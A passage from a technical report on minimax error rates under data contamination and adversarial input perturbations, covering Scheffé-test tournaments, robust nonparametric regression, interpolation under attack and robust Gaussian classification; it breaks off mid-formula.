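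### From the maximum to the sum

An adversary can always supply clean data. Chen and colleagues, in their covariance paper, note a more general version: an adversary with 5% contamination can imitate any adversary with 2%, by drawing the remaining outliers from the clean distribution. So the minimax risk $R(\varepsilon)$ never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, and it is at least the clean risk $R(0)$. The matching argument shows that it is also at least some floor $F(\varepsilon)$. Hence

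$$R(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \max\big(R(0),F(\varepsilon)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(R(0)+F(\varepsilon)\big).$$

In the running example with $\sigma=1$, $d=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and 5% corruption, $R(0)$ is 0.01 and the matching argument gives a lower bound of 0.0044. The risk is at least the larger of the two, 0.01. Half their sum is only 0.0072, so writing the bound as a sum makes it slightly weaker. Authors still use the sum because upper bounds usually have that form.

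The two bounds come from different hard problems. The complexity term uses clean data and a cube of candidate means with diameter of order $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. The floor uses an adversary and two means about $2.5\,\varepsilon\sigma$ apart. The proof is easy because it doesn't require a single problem that is hard in both ways, but it leaves open whether such a problem would force a much larger error than either bound. Ruling that out requires an estimator whose error is at most a constant times the sum of the two bounds.

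### A test that does not use the contamination fraction

In their general theory of Huber contamination, Chen and colleagues build such an estimator from the Scheffé test described earlier. The test compares the observed share of points in the event $A=\{p_0>p_1\}$ with the event's probability under each of the two hypotheses.

For two Gaussians with equal variance, $A$ is the set of points closer to the first mean than to the second. By symmetry, the two probabilities of $A$ are equally far above and below one half, so the test picks whichever mean is closer to the majority of the data points. An outlier counts once, like any other point, no matter how far away it is.

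The error bound has a short proof. Let $t$ be the total variation distance between the hypotheses, and suppose $P_0$ is true.

1. The test can err only if the observed share of points in $A$ is at least $t/2$ away from $P_0(A)$.
2. Contamination moves the expected share by at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Chance must therefore account for the other $t/2-\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones misses its expectation by more than $u$ by $2e^{-2nu^2}$.

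With $u=t/2-\varepsilon$ this is $2e^{-n(t-2\varepsilon)^2/2}$, and the same bound holds when $P_1$ is true. The proof also works for strong contamination, since replacing $\varepsilon n$ points moves the share by at most $\varepsilon$.

The test does not use the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$, which appears only in the analysis. Huber's 1965 test, by contrast, limits how much any single observation can contribute to the likelihood ratio. It minimizes the testing error exactly, but the limits depend on $\varepsilon$, which cannot be determined from the data. Tests by Le Cam and Birgé handle a neighbourhood of each hypothesis measured in Hellinger distance. Such a neighbourhood needs a radius of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ to contain every $\varepsilon$-contaminated version of a distribution. The resulting floor on squared error is of order $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, which makes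 it a hundred times too large at 1% contamination.

### From a test to an estimator

To estimate instead of test, we choose $m$ candidates such that every distribution in the class is within total variation distance $\delta$ of one of them. We then run the Scheffé test on every pair and take the candidate that loses the fewest comparisons as the estimate.

The winner is close to the truth if every test between well-separated candidates gives the correct result. To see why, let $\theta_j$ be a candidate within $\delta$ of the truth, and let $g$ be a distance larger than $8(\varepsilon+\delta)$. Then $\theta_j$ can lose only to candidates within $g/4$ of it. A candidate more than $g$ away from $\theta_j$ loses to all of those candidates and to $\theta_j$, so it has at least one more loss than $\theta_j$ and cannot win.

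There are at most $m^2$ relevant tests, and each fails with a probability that Hoeffding's inequality controls. Setting the total failure probability to $p$ and solving for $g$ gives

$$g=8(\varepsilon+\delta)+4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4m^2/p)}{n}}.$$

The error is at most $g+\delta$, so its square is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2+\delta^2+(\log m)/n$. Choosing the best $\delta$ gives a complexity term plus $\varepsilon^2$. The terms add because contamination only adds to the separation that the tests need, without changing how fast the tests improve with $n$ once the candidates are far enough apart.

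The constants are poor. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guarantee never falls below 0.08 in total variation, while the matching argument only proves that an error of 0.005 is unavoidable. For $\varepsilon\ge1/8$, the guarantee is trivial, since total variation distance never exceeds 1.

In a $d$-dimensional class, $\log m$ is about $d\log(1/\delta)$, and the extra logarithm would worsen the rate. Chen and colleagues remove it by counting the candidates at each distance from the truth separately, since candidates farther out are more numerous but also easier to beat. This argument covers sparse linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise. In the earlier example with 1,000 coefficients, 10 of them non-zero, 100,000 observations and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the complexity term is 0.00056 and the floor is of order 0.000025, so sample size clearly limits the learner in the Gaussian case with Huber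 contamination. For merely sub-Gaussian noise and strong contamination, the known bounds did not determine which term was larger.

The entropy formula for the complexity term can be far too large to be a lower bound, so one has to check it for each class. Chen and colleagues also state that it is a lower bound "under very mild conditions", citing Yang and Barron. Liu and Neykov (2025), in *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes*, dispute this and say they know of no way to derive a matching bound in general. For example, suppose the data are clean and uniform between 0 and an unknown endpoint between 1 and 2. The largest observation estimates the endpoint with a squared error of order $1/n^2$, but the formula gives $(\log n)/n$. The argument at the start of this section still holds because it uses the true clean risk $R(0)$, not the formula.

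### The crossing point

In the running example the two terms are equal when $d/n=\varepsilon^2$, that is, at

$$n\approx\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $d=100$, this is 10,000 points at 10% contamination and a million at 1%. The table shows the sum of the two terms, with $\sigma=1$ and constants ignored.

| $n$ | Complexity term | Sum at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Sum at $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
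| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 | 0.00011 |

At 10% contamination, increasing the sample from 10,000 points to 100,000 cuts the sum of the two bounds by nearly half, but increasing it again to a million cuts the sum by only 8%. At 100,000 points, halving the contamination to 5% helps far more, reducing the sum to 0.0035.

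These crossing points are order-of-magnitude estimates, not recommended sample sizes. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exact matching argument gives a risk floor of at least 0.0195 for a Huber adversary and about 0.064 for a strong one. The clean risk falls to those levels at about 5,100 and 1,600 points, respectively, well before 10,000.

For a fixed sample size, contamination leaves the rate unchanged as long as the share $\varepsilon$ of outliers is at most $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is $\sqrt{nd}$ outliers. When $d = 100$, that is 1,000 outliers among 10,000 points and 10,000 among a million, so the tolerable number grows with $n$ while the tolerable share shrinks. Tukey's median tolerates this many, but the coordinatewise median keeps the clean rate only up to about $\sqrt n$ outliers, or 100 among 10,000. The number $\sqrt{nd}$ grows with the dimension only because the error on clean data grows too,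 so it takes more outliers to increase the error noticeably.

Simulations by Chen and colleagues fit the additive form $\sqrt{d/n}+\varepsilon$. They estimated a $10\times10$ covariance matrix from 200 to 2,000 points in five scenarios, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.1. The outliers all sat at a single point in three scenarios, and of the other two, one had uniform outliers and one had Gaussian outliers. The error of their depth-based estimator, a relative of Tukey's median, grew roughly linearly with $\varepsilon$. But the simulations tested only these three kinds of outliers, not the worst possible ones.

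### How many outliers can an estimator tolerate?

The point where more data stops helping depends on the class and the loss, since both terms do. Bateni and Dalalyan show this in the vote-share problem from the beginning of this report, where each observation is a vector of proportions and the task is to estimate the mean. Suppose only $s$ entries of the mean are non-zero.

| Distance between estimate and truth | Minimax error | Tolerable share of outliers | Number for $s=100$, $n=10{,}000$ |
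|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\sqrt{s/n}+\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{s/n}$ | 1,000 |
| Hellinger | $\sqrt{s/n}+\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $s/n$ | 100 |
| Euclidean | $\sqrt{1/n}+\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{1/n}$ | 100 |

The plain sample average attains all three rates. Proportions lie between 0 and 1, so a rigged return can move the average only slightly.

For a density on the unit interval with smoothness $\beta$, Chen and colleagues prove that the minimax rate for the squared total variation distance is

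$$n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+1}}\ \vee\ \varepsilon^2.$$

The clean rate therefore holds with up to about $n^{(\beta+1)/(2\beta+1)}$ outliers. With 10,000 observations, that is 464 outliers for $\beta=1$ and 251 for $\beta=2$, and the number approaches 100 as the density becomes smoother. A smoother density is easier to estimate from clean data, so fewer outliers are needed before the floor exceeds the clean rate.

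Changing the loss can lower the number of tolerable outliers much further. Liu and Neykov use the integrated squared difference between densities and let a strong adversary corrupt up to a third of the data. They compare the uniform density with one that is 1/2 on the first stretch of length $\varepsilon/2$, 3/2 on the last stretch of that length, and 1 in between. The total variation distance is $\varepsilon/4$, which the adversary can hide, and the integrated squared difference is also $\varepsilon/4$. The floor is therefore of order $\varepsilon$ for any class that contains such pairs, such as the increasing densities with values between 1/2 and 3/2. The clean rate for that class is $n^{-2/3}$ under either loss. With 10,000 observations, that rate holds with up to about 464 outliers under total variation, but only about 22 under the integrated squared difference.

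### Smooth regression with evenly spread outliers

Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model*, find the same separation in regression, with an estimator that is easy to compute. The inputs form an even grid in the $d$-dimensional unit cube. At each grid point, the response is the value of $f$ plus Gaussian noise with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and anything at all with probability $\varepsilon$. For functions of smoothness $\beta$, the minimax rate for the integrated squared error is

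$$n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}+\varepsilon^2.$$

This floor is lower than the one for a strong adversary, which is at least of order $\varepsilon^{5/3}$ in one dimension with $\beta=2$. At 1% contamination, ignoring constants, this floor is 0.0001 and the strong adversary's is 0.00046. A strong adversary can concentrate all its corruptions on the few points under a narrow bump. Here every grid point has the same chance of corruption, so to hide the difference between two functions, the adversary has to match their responses at each input separately. It can do this only where the functions differ by no more than about $2.5\,\varepsilon$.

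The estimator of Du and colleagues divides the cube into small bins and takes the median response in each bin. For $\beta\le1$ this is enough. For smoother functions, they then apply an ordinary smoothing method to the medians. When $\beta\le 1$, three things contribute to the squared error:

- The function varies within a bin, which contributes $L^2w^{2\beta}$ for bins of width $w$, where $L$ bounds how fast the function can change.
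- A median of $k$ noisy responses has a variance of order $1/k$.
- Outliers shift the median by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, provided they make up less than a quarter of the bin. This holds for all bins at once with high probability, because chance spreads the outliers evenly.

The bin width balances the variation within bins against the noise, as it would with clean data, and does not depend on $\varepsilon^2$. With $d=\beta=L=1$ and 10,000 observations, this gives about 22 bins of about 460 points each. At 5% contamination, a typical bin holds 23 outliers, and the two terms of the rate are 0.0022 and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0025$.

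The floor does not depend on $L$, which Du and colleagues call a "de-coupling" of benign and adversarial noise. Some sensible methods, however, have an error that grows with $L$. One is to use the bound $|f|\le L$ to cut off responses beyond $L+1$, then smooth the rest. An adversary can place all its outliers at the cut-off and cause a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2(L+1)^2$. With $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 1.2 instead of 0.01. In Du and colleagues' simulations with 10% contamination, the cut-off method got worse as $L$ grew, but the binned median did not.

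### When almost half the data are corrupted

*Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (Prasadan and Neykov, 2024) proves that the terms separate for the Gaussian mean, even under strong contamination. When the mean lies in a known bounded star-shaped set, the estimator doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$ or $\sigma$, but if the noise is sub-Gaussian with an unknown shape, it needs $\varepsilon$ and an upper bound on $\sigma$. The paper assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays a fixed distance below $1/2$, and its constants depend on that distance.

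In October 2026, Peng and Neykov removed this restriction. For a strong adversary that corrupts $k=\varepsilon n<n/2$ points, and with no prior knowledge of the mean, the minimax rate is

$$\max\left\{\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,n},\ \ \varepsilon^2\sigma^2\Big(1+\log\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big)\right\}.$$

The contamination fraction now appears in both terms. The complexity term is the same as for $n(1-2\varepsilon)$ clean points, and the floor has an extra logarithm. Up to $\varepsilon=3/8$, these changes are at most factors of 4 and 2.4, so the simpler formula was good enough there. They matter closer to one half. The table lists values for $\sigma=1$, $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, and its last column gives the sample size at which the two terms are equal.

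| $\varepsilon$ | Effective sample size | Complexity term | Robustness term | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.0125 | 0.012 | 10,200 |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 1,200 |
| 0.49 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 4,200 |
| 0.499 | 20 | 5 | 1.80 | 28,000 |

At $\varepsilon=0.49$, the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to 200. The simpler formula would give $0.01+0.24=0.25$, but the correct terms add up to 1.68. As contamination grows, the crossing point first falls because the floor rises. It then rises as $\varepsilon$ nears one half, because the complexity term grows much faster than the logarithmic floor. More data then keep helping for longer, but the floor is very high.

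**Why the sample shrinks.** In Peng and Neykov's argument, the adversary now cancels good points with bad ones, which makes the complexity term larger than doing nothing would. Suppose the true mean is drawn from a known prior distribution.

1. The adversary leaves $n-2k$ points alone.
2. It draws a decoy mean from the posterior distribution given those points. This is the distribution that describes what they reveal about the true mean.
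3. It sorts the other $2k$ points into pairs and, in each pair, replaces one point at random with a draw from the Gaussian centred at the decoy.

Each pair now contains one genuine point and one fake. With enough pairs, the statistician may work out both means, but not which is the decoy. Given the untouched points, the true mean and the decoy are independent draws from the posterior, and the pairs are symmetric in the two. So every estimate is, on average, as far from one as from the other, and its expected squared error is at least a quarter of the expected squared distance between them. That expected squared distance is twice the posterior variance, and the posterior variance is the smallest average risk possible with $n-2k$ clean points. The adversary therefore forces at least half of that risk.

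Fano's method with a local packing then gives a bound of order $\sigma^2d/(n-2k)$. The wide Gaussian prior that gave the exact clean risk earlier gives $\sigma^2d/(2(n-2k))$ here. At $\varepsilon=0.49$ this second bound is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for an adversary that does nothing. Below $\varepsilon=1/4$, the adversary that does nothing gives the larger bound, because the second bound loses a factor of two.

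**Why the floor rises.** The adversary makes data from either hypothesis look like draws from their midpoint, as it did with the fair coin and the 60% coin. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be Gaussians with total variation distance just under $2\varepsilon$, and let $\bar P$ be their equal mixture, which is just under $\varepsilon$ away from each. Whichever hypothesis is true, the adversary can pair each clean point with a draw from $\bar P$ so that the two differ with probability just under $\varepsilon$. Where they differ, it replaces the clean point with the draw, as in Li and Neykov's proof for regression. Peng and Neykov leave a margin of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the distance, so that the probability of more than $k$ points differing is below $1/8$. When at most $k$ differ, the statistician sees the draws from $\bar P$ under either hypothesis, and Le Cam's two-point bound applies.

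As the gap $\Delta$ between the two means grows, the overlap between the Gaussians, defined as one minus their total variation distance, shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. The adversary needs an overlap of about $1-2\varepsilon$, so $\Delta^2$ can grow like $\sigma^2\log\frac1{1-2\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.49$ the exact calculation gives $\Delta=4.65\sigma$, and every estimator misses one of the two means by at least $2.33\sigma$ in large samples. The squared error of 5.4 is larger than the 1.18 in the table because the rate ignores constants. In one dimension with unlimited data, the median's worst-case error is exactly $2.33\sigma$, because the adversary can push it to the 99th percentile of the clean distribution but no further.

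To show that nothing worse happens, Peng and Neykov prove an upper bound by running a tournament on a tree. They pick a winner from a coarse set of candidates, then repeat with a finer set around that winner, comparing pairs by the majority count described above. The error bound from Hoeffding's inequality is too weak here. At $\varepsilon=0.49$ and $n=10{,}000$, its exponent is at most 2 however far apart the candidates are, so it cannot guarantee a total error below 0.54 for even a single test.

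A more careful count does better. If the adversary supplies $\varepsilon n$ points on the wrong side, a majority still requires $(\frac12-\varepsilon)n$ clean points to fall there too. Each does so with probability at most $e^{-\Delta^2/(8\sigma^2)}$, and there are at most $\big(\frac{2e}{1-2\varepsilon}\big)^{(\frac12-\varepsilon)n}$ ways to choose which ones. The probability of a wrong majority is therefore at most

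$$\exp\left[-\frac{n(1-2\varepsilon)}2\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2}-\log\frac{2e}{1-2\varepsilon}\right)\right].$$

This expression shows both features of the new rate. The effective sample size multiplies the exponent, and the logarithm sets the smallest gap at which the test works.

Peng and Neykov point out that the same logarithm appears under Huber contamination, but that the error can be much smaller if the outliers must be Gaussian with shifted means. They leave open the cases of unknown $\sigma$ and of heavier-tailed noise near the breakdown point.

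## Perturbed inputs at test time: a loss that remains even when the truth is known

An adversary who corrupts training data harms only the learning, so a statistician who already knew the true parameter would lose nothing. Suppose instead that the training data are clean, but an adversary may move each input by up to $r$ before the trained model receives it. Then even a model that contains the exact true function makes errors, because it has access only to the moved input, not the original.

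### The best answer to a displaced input

In the regression problem of Peng and Yang, the true input is $x$, the model receives some $x'$ within distance $r$ of it, and the loss is $|f(x)-\hat f(x')|$ for the worst such pair. To find the smallest possible loss, fix $x'$ first. The true input may lie anywhere within $r$ of $x'$, so the true value may be as low as the minimum of $f$ in that neighbourhood or as high as the maximum. The model can give only one answer. Any answer misses one of the two extremes by at least half the distance between them, and the midpoint misses neither by more than that. Taking the worst $x'$ gives what Peng and Yang call the ideal adversarial loss:

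$$L^*(f)=\frac12\,\sup_{x'}\Big[\sup_{\|x-x'\|\le r}f(x)\ -\inf_{\|x-x'\|\le r}f(x)\Big].$$

This formula depends only on how much the true function varies within the distance the adversary can move an input, not on the sample size.

For a straight line $f(x)=Lx$, the values of $f$ within $r$ of $x'$ run from $L(x'-r)$ to $L(x'+r)$, and half that range is $Lr$. With slope 2 and radius 0.05, no model can guarantee an error below 0.1. The midpoint is $Lx'$, so away from the ends of the line the best predictor is the true function.

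Predicting with the true function isn't always optimal. Take a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=\tfrac12$. Near the jump, the best prediction is $\tfrac12$, which is off by at most $\tfrac12$, while the true function can be off by 1. In general, the true function's loss is at most twice the ideal loss. The loss at a jump also doesn't shrink with the perturbation radius, because even a tiny perturbation can move a nearby input across the jump.

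### Adding the cost of learning

Let $R_r(f,\hat f)$ be the expected loss under perturbations of size $r$, so that $R_0$ is the risk without an adversary. The lower bound follows from two inequalities. First, $R_r\ge R_0$, because the adversary can leave every input unchanged. Second, $R_r\ge L^*(f)$, because no estimator can have a smaller loss than the best predictor chosen with knowledge of $f$.

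For the upper bound, Peng and Yang use a plug-in estimator. It first fits an ordinary estimate $\tilde f$ to the clean training data. When it receives an input $x'$, it looks up the highest and lowest values of $\tilde f$ within $r$ of $x'$ and answers with their midpoint. If $\tilde f$ is within $e$ of $f$ everywhere, its highest and lowest values in any neighbourhood are within $e$ of the true ones. The midpoint is then within $e$ of the ideal answer, and the loss is at most $L^*(f)+e$. Averaging over training samples gives

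$$R_r(f,\hat f)\ \le\ R_0(f,\tilde f)+L^*(f).$$

With the maximum-to-sum step from the previous section, the two halves combine into

$$\inf_{\hat f}\sup_{f}R_r(f,\hat f)\ \asymp\ \inf_{\hat f}\sup_{f}R_0(f,\hat f)\ +\ \sup_{f}L^*(f).$$

If $\tilde f$ is exactly minimax for clean inputs, the lower bound is the larger of the two terms and the upper bound is their sum, so the bounds differ by at most a factor of two, which is unusually good. The theorem covers any class of functions and any set of allowed displacements that includes zero displacement. Its main limitation is that computing the plug-in estimator requires knowing that set.

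The midpoint step also helped in one of Peng and Yang's simulations, which used 200 training points in a square and the distance from the centre as the true function. It lowered the adversarial risk of a standard local estimator from 0.0273 to 0.0221. Adding a ridge penalty, which approximates the common defence of training on perturbed examples, lowered the risk only to 0.0271. The penalty limits how steep the estimate is at each point separately, but the estimate can still vary from one point to the next.

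### Smooth functions

For functions of smoothness $\beta$ on the $d$-dimensional unit cube, with Gaussian noise in the training data, the theorem gives the rate

$$r^{\min(1,\beta)}+\Big(\frac{n}{\log n}\Big)^{-\frac{\beta}{2\beta+d}}.$$

The complexity term is the known rate for estimating the whole function when the loss is the largest error at any point. The robustness term depends on how much the function can change over a distance $r$. This is about $r^\beta$ when $\beta<1$, but only proportional to $r$ when $\beta\ge1$, because the slope is then bounded. Smoothness beyond 1 doesn't lower this term, because a straight line is as smooth as a function can be and still gives a loss of $Lr$.

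In one dimension with $\beta=2$ and 10,000 training points, the complexity term is 0.061 if we ignore constants, so perturbations up to about that size leave the rate unchanged. With a million points, the complexity term falls to 0.011, and so does the radius at which perturbations begin to affect the rate. The tolerable share of outliers in training data shrinks in the same way as the sample grows.

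The shape of the adversary's neighbourhood doesn't matter here, because functions in this class may be equally rough in every direction. If the smoothness varies by direction, the direction of attack matters. Peng and Yang show that an adversary who can move coordinate $i$ by $r_i$, when the function has smoothness $\beta_i\le1$ along that coordinate, adds a term equal to the largest of the $r_i^{\beta_i}$. Moving an input by 0.01 adds about 0.1 along a coordinate with smoothness $\tfrac12$, but only 0.01 along one with smoothness 1.

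### When the loss is an average

The worst single input may be too strict a standard, since a model can be poor at a few inputs and good at almost all others. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, take the average over random inputs instead, with the adversary displacing each one as harmfully as possible. For the squared loss the minimax rate is

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}},$$

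so averaging removes the logarithm but not the robustness term. The set of allowed displacements may now differ from input to input. It only has to include movements of order $r$ along one direction common to all inputs.

A short argument shows why the loss still has a lower bound after averaging over inputs. Let $f(x)=Lx$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and pair each input $x$ with $x+2r$. The adversary can move both to $x+r$, where the model makes a single prediction. The true values differ by $2Lr$, so the two losses add up to at least $2Lr$. Averaging over all pairs gives an expected absolute loss of at least $Lr(1-2r)$, with the small correction due to inputs near the ends that have no partner.

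In their own proof, Peng and Yang build a single family of functions that is hard for both reasons. The usual family for Fano's method adds small bumps to the zero function, and the resulting functions are too flat for the adversary to exploit. Peng and Yang instead add the bumps to a base function that already rises and falls by about $r^{\min(1,\beta)}$ over distances of order $r$. Any estimate close to the base function on average must also rise and fall, so the adversary can exploit it.

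The table shows the radius at which the two terms are equal, for $d=1$ and ignoring constants.

| Smoothness $\beta$ | 10,000 training points | 1,000,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

The radius the adversary needs to do noticeable harm is largest at $\beta=1$. Rougher functions change more over a short distance, so a small displacement does more harm. For smoother functions, a displacement does the same harm as at $\beta=1$, but the error without an adversary is lower, so the harm becomes noticeable at a smaller radius.

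To attain this rate, Peng and Yang divide the cube into cells and fit one polynomial per cell, using training points within a distance of order

$$\max\big(r,\ n^{-\frac{1}{2\beta+d}}\big).$$

The second quantity is the usual choice without an adversary. When $r$ is larger, the estimator averages over a wider area, which leaves fewer random errors within the adversary's reach. For the binned median with corrupted responses, by contrast, the best bin width did not depend on the contamination fraction. Another version of the estimator chooses the width from the data, without knowing $\beta$ or $r$, and loses at most a logarithmic factor.

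Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove the same two-term rate for Sobolev classes, which measure smoothness on average over the cube instead of at every point. Such functions can be unbounded when the smoothness is at most $d/2$, and they show that no single estimator then attains the rate for every radius. They also analyse very wide neural networks in a regime where training behaves like a classical kernel method. These networks reach the optimal rate with early stopping, but their adversarial risk diverges if training continues until they fit the data exactly.

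### Models that fit their training data exactly

An exact fit is so harmful because an adversary can move a new input onto a training input $X_i$, where a model that reproduces every noisy training response has an error equal to the noise $\xi_i$. Without an adversary, this error can be harmless, because the model can return to a good estimate immediately next to each training point and a new input almost never lands exactly on one. Some exactly fitting estimators do reach the optimal rate for clean inputs.

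Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that every estimator with an exact fit pays a third term in its squared error, of order

$$\int \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i:\ \|X_i-x\|\le r}\xi_i^2\Big]dx,$$

where the maximum is zero if no training point lies within reach of $x$. In one dimension with 10,000 evenly spread training points, a radius of 0.0001 already puts about two of them within reach of a typical input. The squared error is then of order $\sigma^2$, the variance of the noise. That radius is 250 times smaller than the 0.025 at which perturbations begin to affect the best estimators for $\beta=2$.

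More data makes this worse. At a radius of 0.01, about 20 of 1,000 training points are within reach of a typical input, and the largest error among them is usually around $2.1\sigma$. With a million training points, 20,000 are within reach and the largest error is around $4.1\sigma$. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". An estimator that smooths over the noise avoids the third term altogether, so the curse is not a limit on learning in general. They also show that a model can still achieve the optimal rate if it is allowed to miss each response by a large enough margin.

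### A floor that disappears from the excess risk

The floor that Li and Neykov found for corrupted training pairs would not affect someone who knew $f$, and trustworthy data would remove it. The ideal adversarial loss remains even with unlimited clean data and full knowledge of $f$, because the model does not receive the input's true position. Only changing the prediction problem can reduce this loss, for example by using a more reliable sensor that limits the adversary to a smaller $r$.

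The ideal loss cancels out if we measure the excess risk, $R_r(f,\hat f)-L^*(f)$. For the plug-in estimator, the upper bound becomes

$$R_r(f,\hat f)-L^*(f)\ \le\ R_0(f,\tilde f),$$

and the right-hand side tends to zero as the sample grows. So the same estimator, on the same problem, has an error floor in total risk, which is what users of the model experience, and none in excess risk. A claim that robustness has an unavoidable cost needs to specify which one it refers to.

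### Two Gaussian classes

In classification, a perturbation can increase the amount of data needed even when a nearly perfect robust classifier exists. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Inputs in $d$ dimensions come from a Gaussian with mean $y\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta$ is unknown and has length about $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The adversary may change every coordinate of a new input by up to $r$. The classifier makes a robust error if any allowed change leads it to the wrong label.

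Without an adversary, one training example is enough for an error of at most 1% when $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get $w$, then labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with $w$. The two vectors share the component $\theta$, which contributes about $d$ to the inner product. The inner product of their noise vectors has a typical size of $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, which is at most a small constant times $d$. So the sign is almost always correct, even though $w$ is a very poor estimate of $\theta$ in each coordinate.

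An adversary can exploit those poor coordinates because it can shift the inner product by $r$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$, and most of that sum is noise. With $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=6.5$ and $r=0.25$, the template from one example has an error of about 1% on clean inputs and 77% on perturbed ones. Averaging six examples lowers the error on perturbed inputs to about 1%. At $d=100$ million, with $\sigma$ raised so that one example still gives a clean error of 1%, it takes about 210 examples to get the error on perturbed inputs that low.

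Schmidt and colleagues prove that for radii between about $d^{-1/4}$ and a constant, averaging of order $r^2\sqrt d$ examples suffices for a robust error of 1%. For the lower bound, they set $\sigma$ to a constant times $d^{1/4}$ and show that every learning method has a robust error close to one half if

$$n\ \le\ c\,\frac{r^2\sqrt d}{\log d}.$$

The proof resembles the matching argument for corrupted data, but here the adversary matches the two classes instead of two possible truths:

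1. Draw $\theta$ from a standard Gaussian prior. Given the training data, the distribution of $\theta$ is again Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ that the data determine.
2. From the learner's point of view, a new input from class $+1$ then follows a Gaussian centred at $\mu$, and one from class $-1$ a Gaussian with the same spread centred at $-\mu$.
3. If no coordinate of $\mu$ exceeds $r$ in size, the adversary subtracts $\mu$ from inputs of class $+1$ and adds it to inputs of class $-1$. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred at zero, and every classifier is wrong half the time.
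4. Each coordinate of $\mu$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. The largest of $d$ such coordinates is at most about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that, so it stays below $r$ as long as $n$ is below a constant times $r^2\sigma^2/\log d$.

The adversary in this proof needs the training data but not the classifier. It adds the same vector to every input of a class, and this works against every learning method. As the sample grows, $\mu$ approaches $\theta$, whose coordinates are mostly too large for the adversary to cancel, and the argument stops working. The adversary therefore raises the number of examples required, but there is no error floor here for small $r$.

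### Unlabelled data, thresholds and images

One reply to this result is that the additional examples don't need labels. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) cites three 2019 papers, by Carmon, Stanforth, Zhai and their co-authors, which showed that with enough unlabelled data, a learner can reach high robust accuracy with no more labelled data than ordinary learning requires.

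In the Gaussian problem, for example, one labelled example gives a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs. The learner uses it to label further inputs and averages them as if those labels were true. The few wrong labels barely change the average. The lower bound still holds, because it applies to the total number of inputs needed, labelled or not. But where unlabelled inputs are cheap and labels expensive, robustness may add little to the cost of collecting data. The method needs clean unlabelled inputs and a first classifier that is already accurate on them.

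The gap also depends on the distribution of the data. In a second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the pattern of its class with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for clean inputs. A linear classifier adds up the coordinates, each of which favours the right class by $2\tau$ on average. The adversary can push each coordinate by $r$ in the wrong direction. For $r<3\tau$, learning a robust linear classifier takes at least about $r^2d/\log d$ examples, which is of order $\sqrt d/\log d$ when $r$ is comparable to $\tau$. When $r$ exceeds $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, regardless of the amount of data.

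If the classifier first applies a non-linear step that rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$, it restores the original input exactly for any $r<1$, so one example suffices for robust accuracy as well. The lower bound for linear classifiers therefore does not extend to non-linear ones, whereas the lower bound in the Gaussian model applies to every method.

Schmidt and colleagues tested both ideas on images. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most pixels are nearly black or white, and building a rounding step into the network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. The rounding step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On a third set, with more than 600,000 images of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller sample size than robust accuracy did.

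On CIFAR-10, a network trained on perturbed images fitted its training set almost perfectly even under attack. On new images it was right 87% of the time without an adversary and 47% with one. If robustness requires more data, we would expect such a gap to appear only on new images. But these experiments used one training method and a few network designs, so they can't show that every method needs more images. The 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018, so it isn't an estimate of what networks can achieve in 2026.

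### Excess risk in the Gaussian problem

Dan and colleagues ask how fast a learner approaches the best robust classifier for the same two Gaussian classes. They allow any covariance matrix and any convex, symmetric set of perturbations. For simplicity, let the variance be 1 in every coordinate and write $\theta$ for the mean of class $+1$, as before. The adversary's best strategy is to move the two class means as close together as it can. The distance that remains is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio,

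$$s=2\min_{z}\|\theta-z\|,$$

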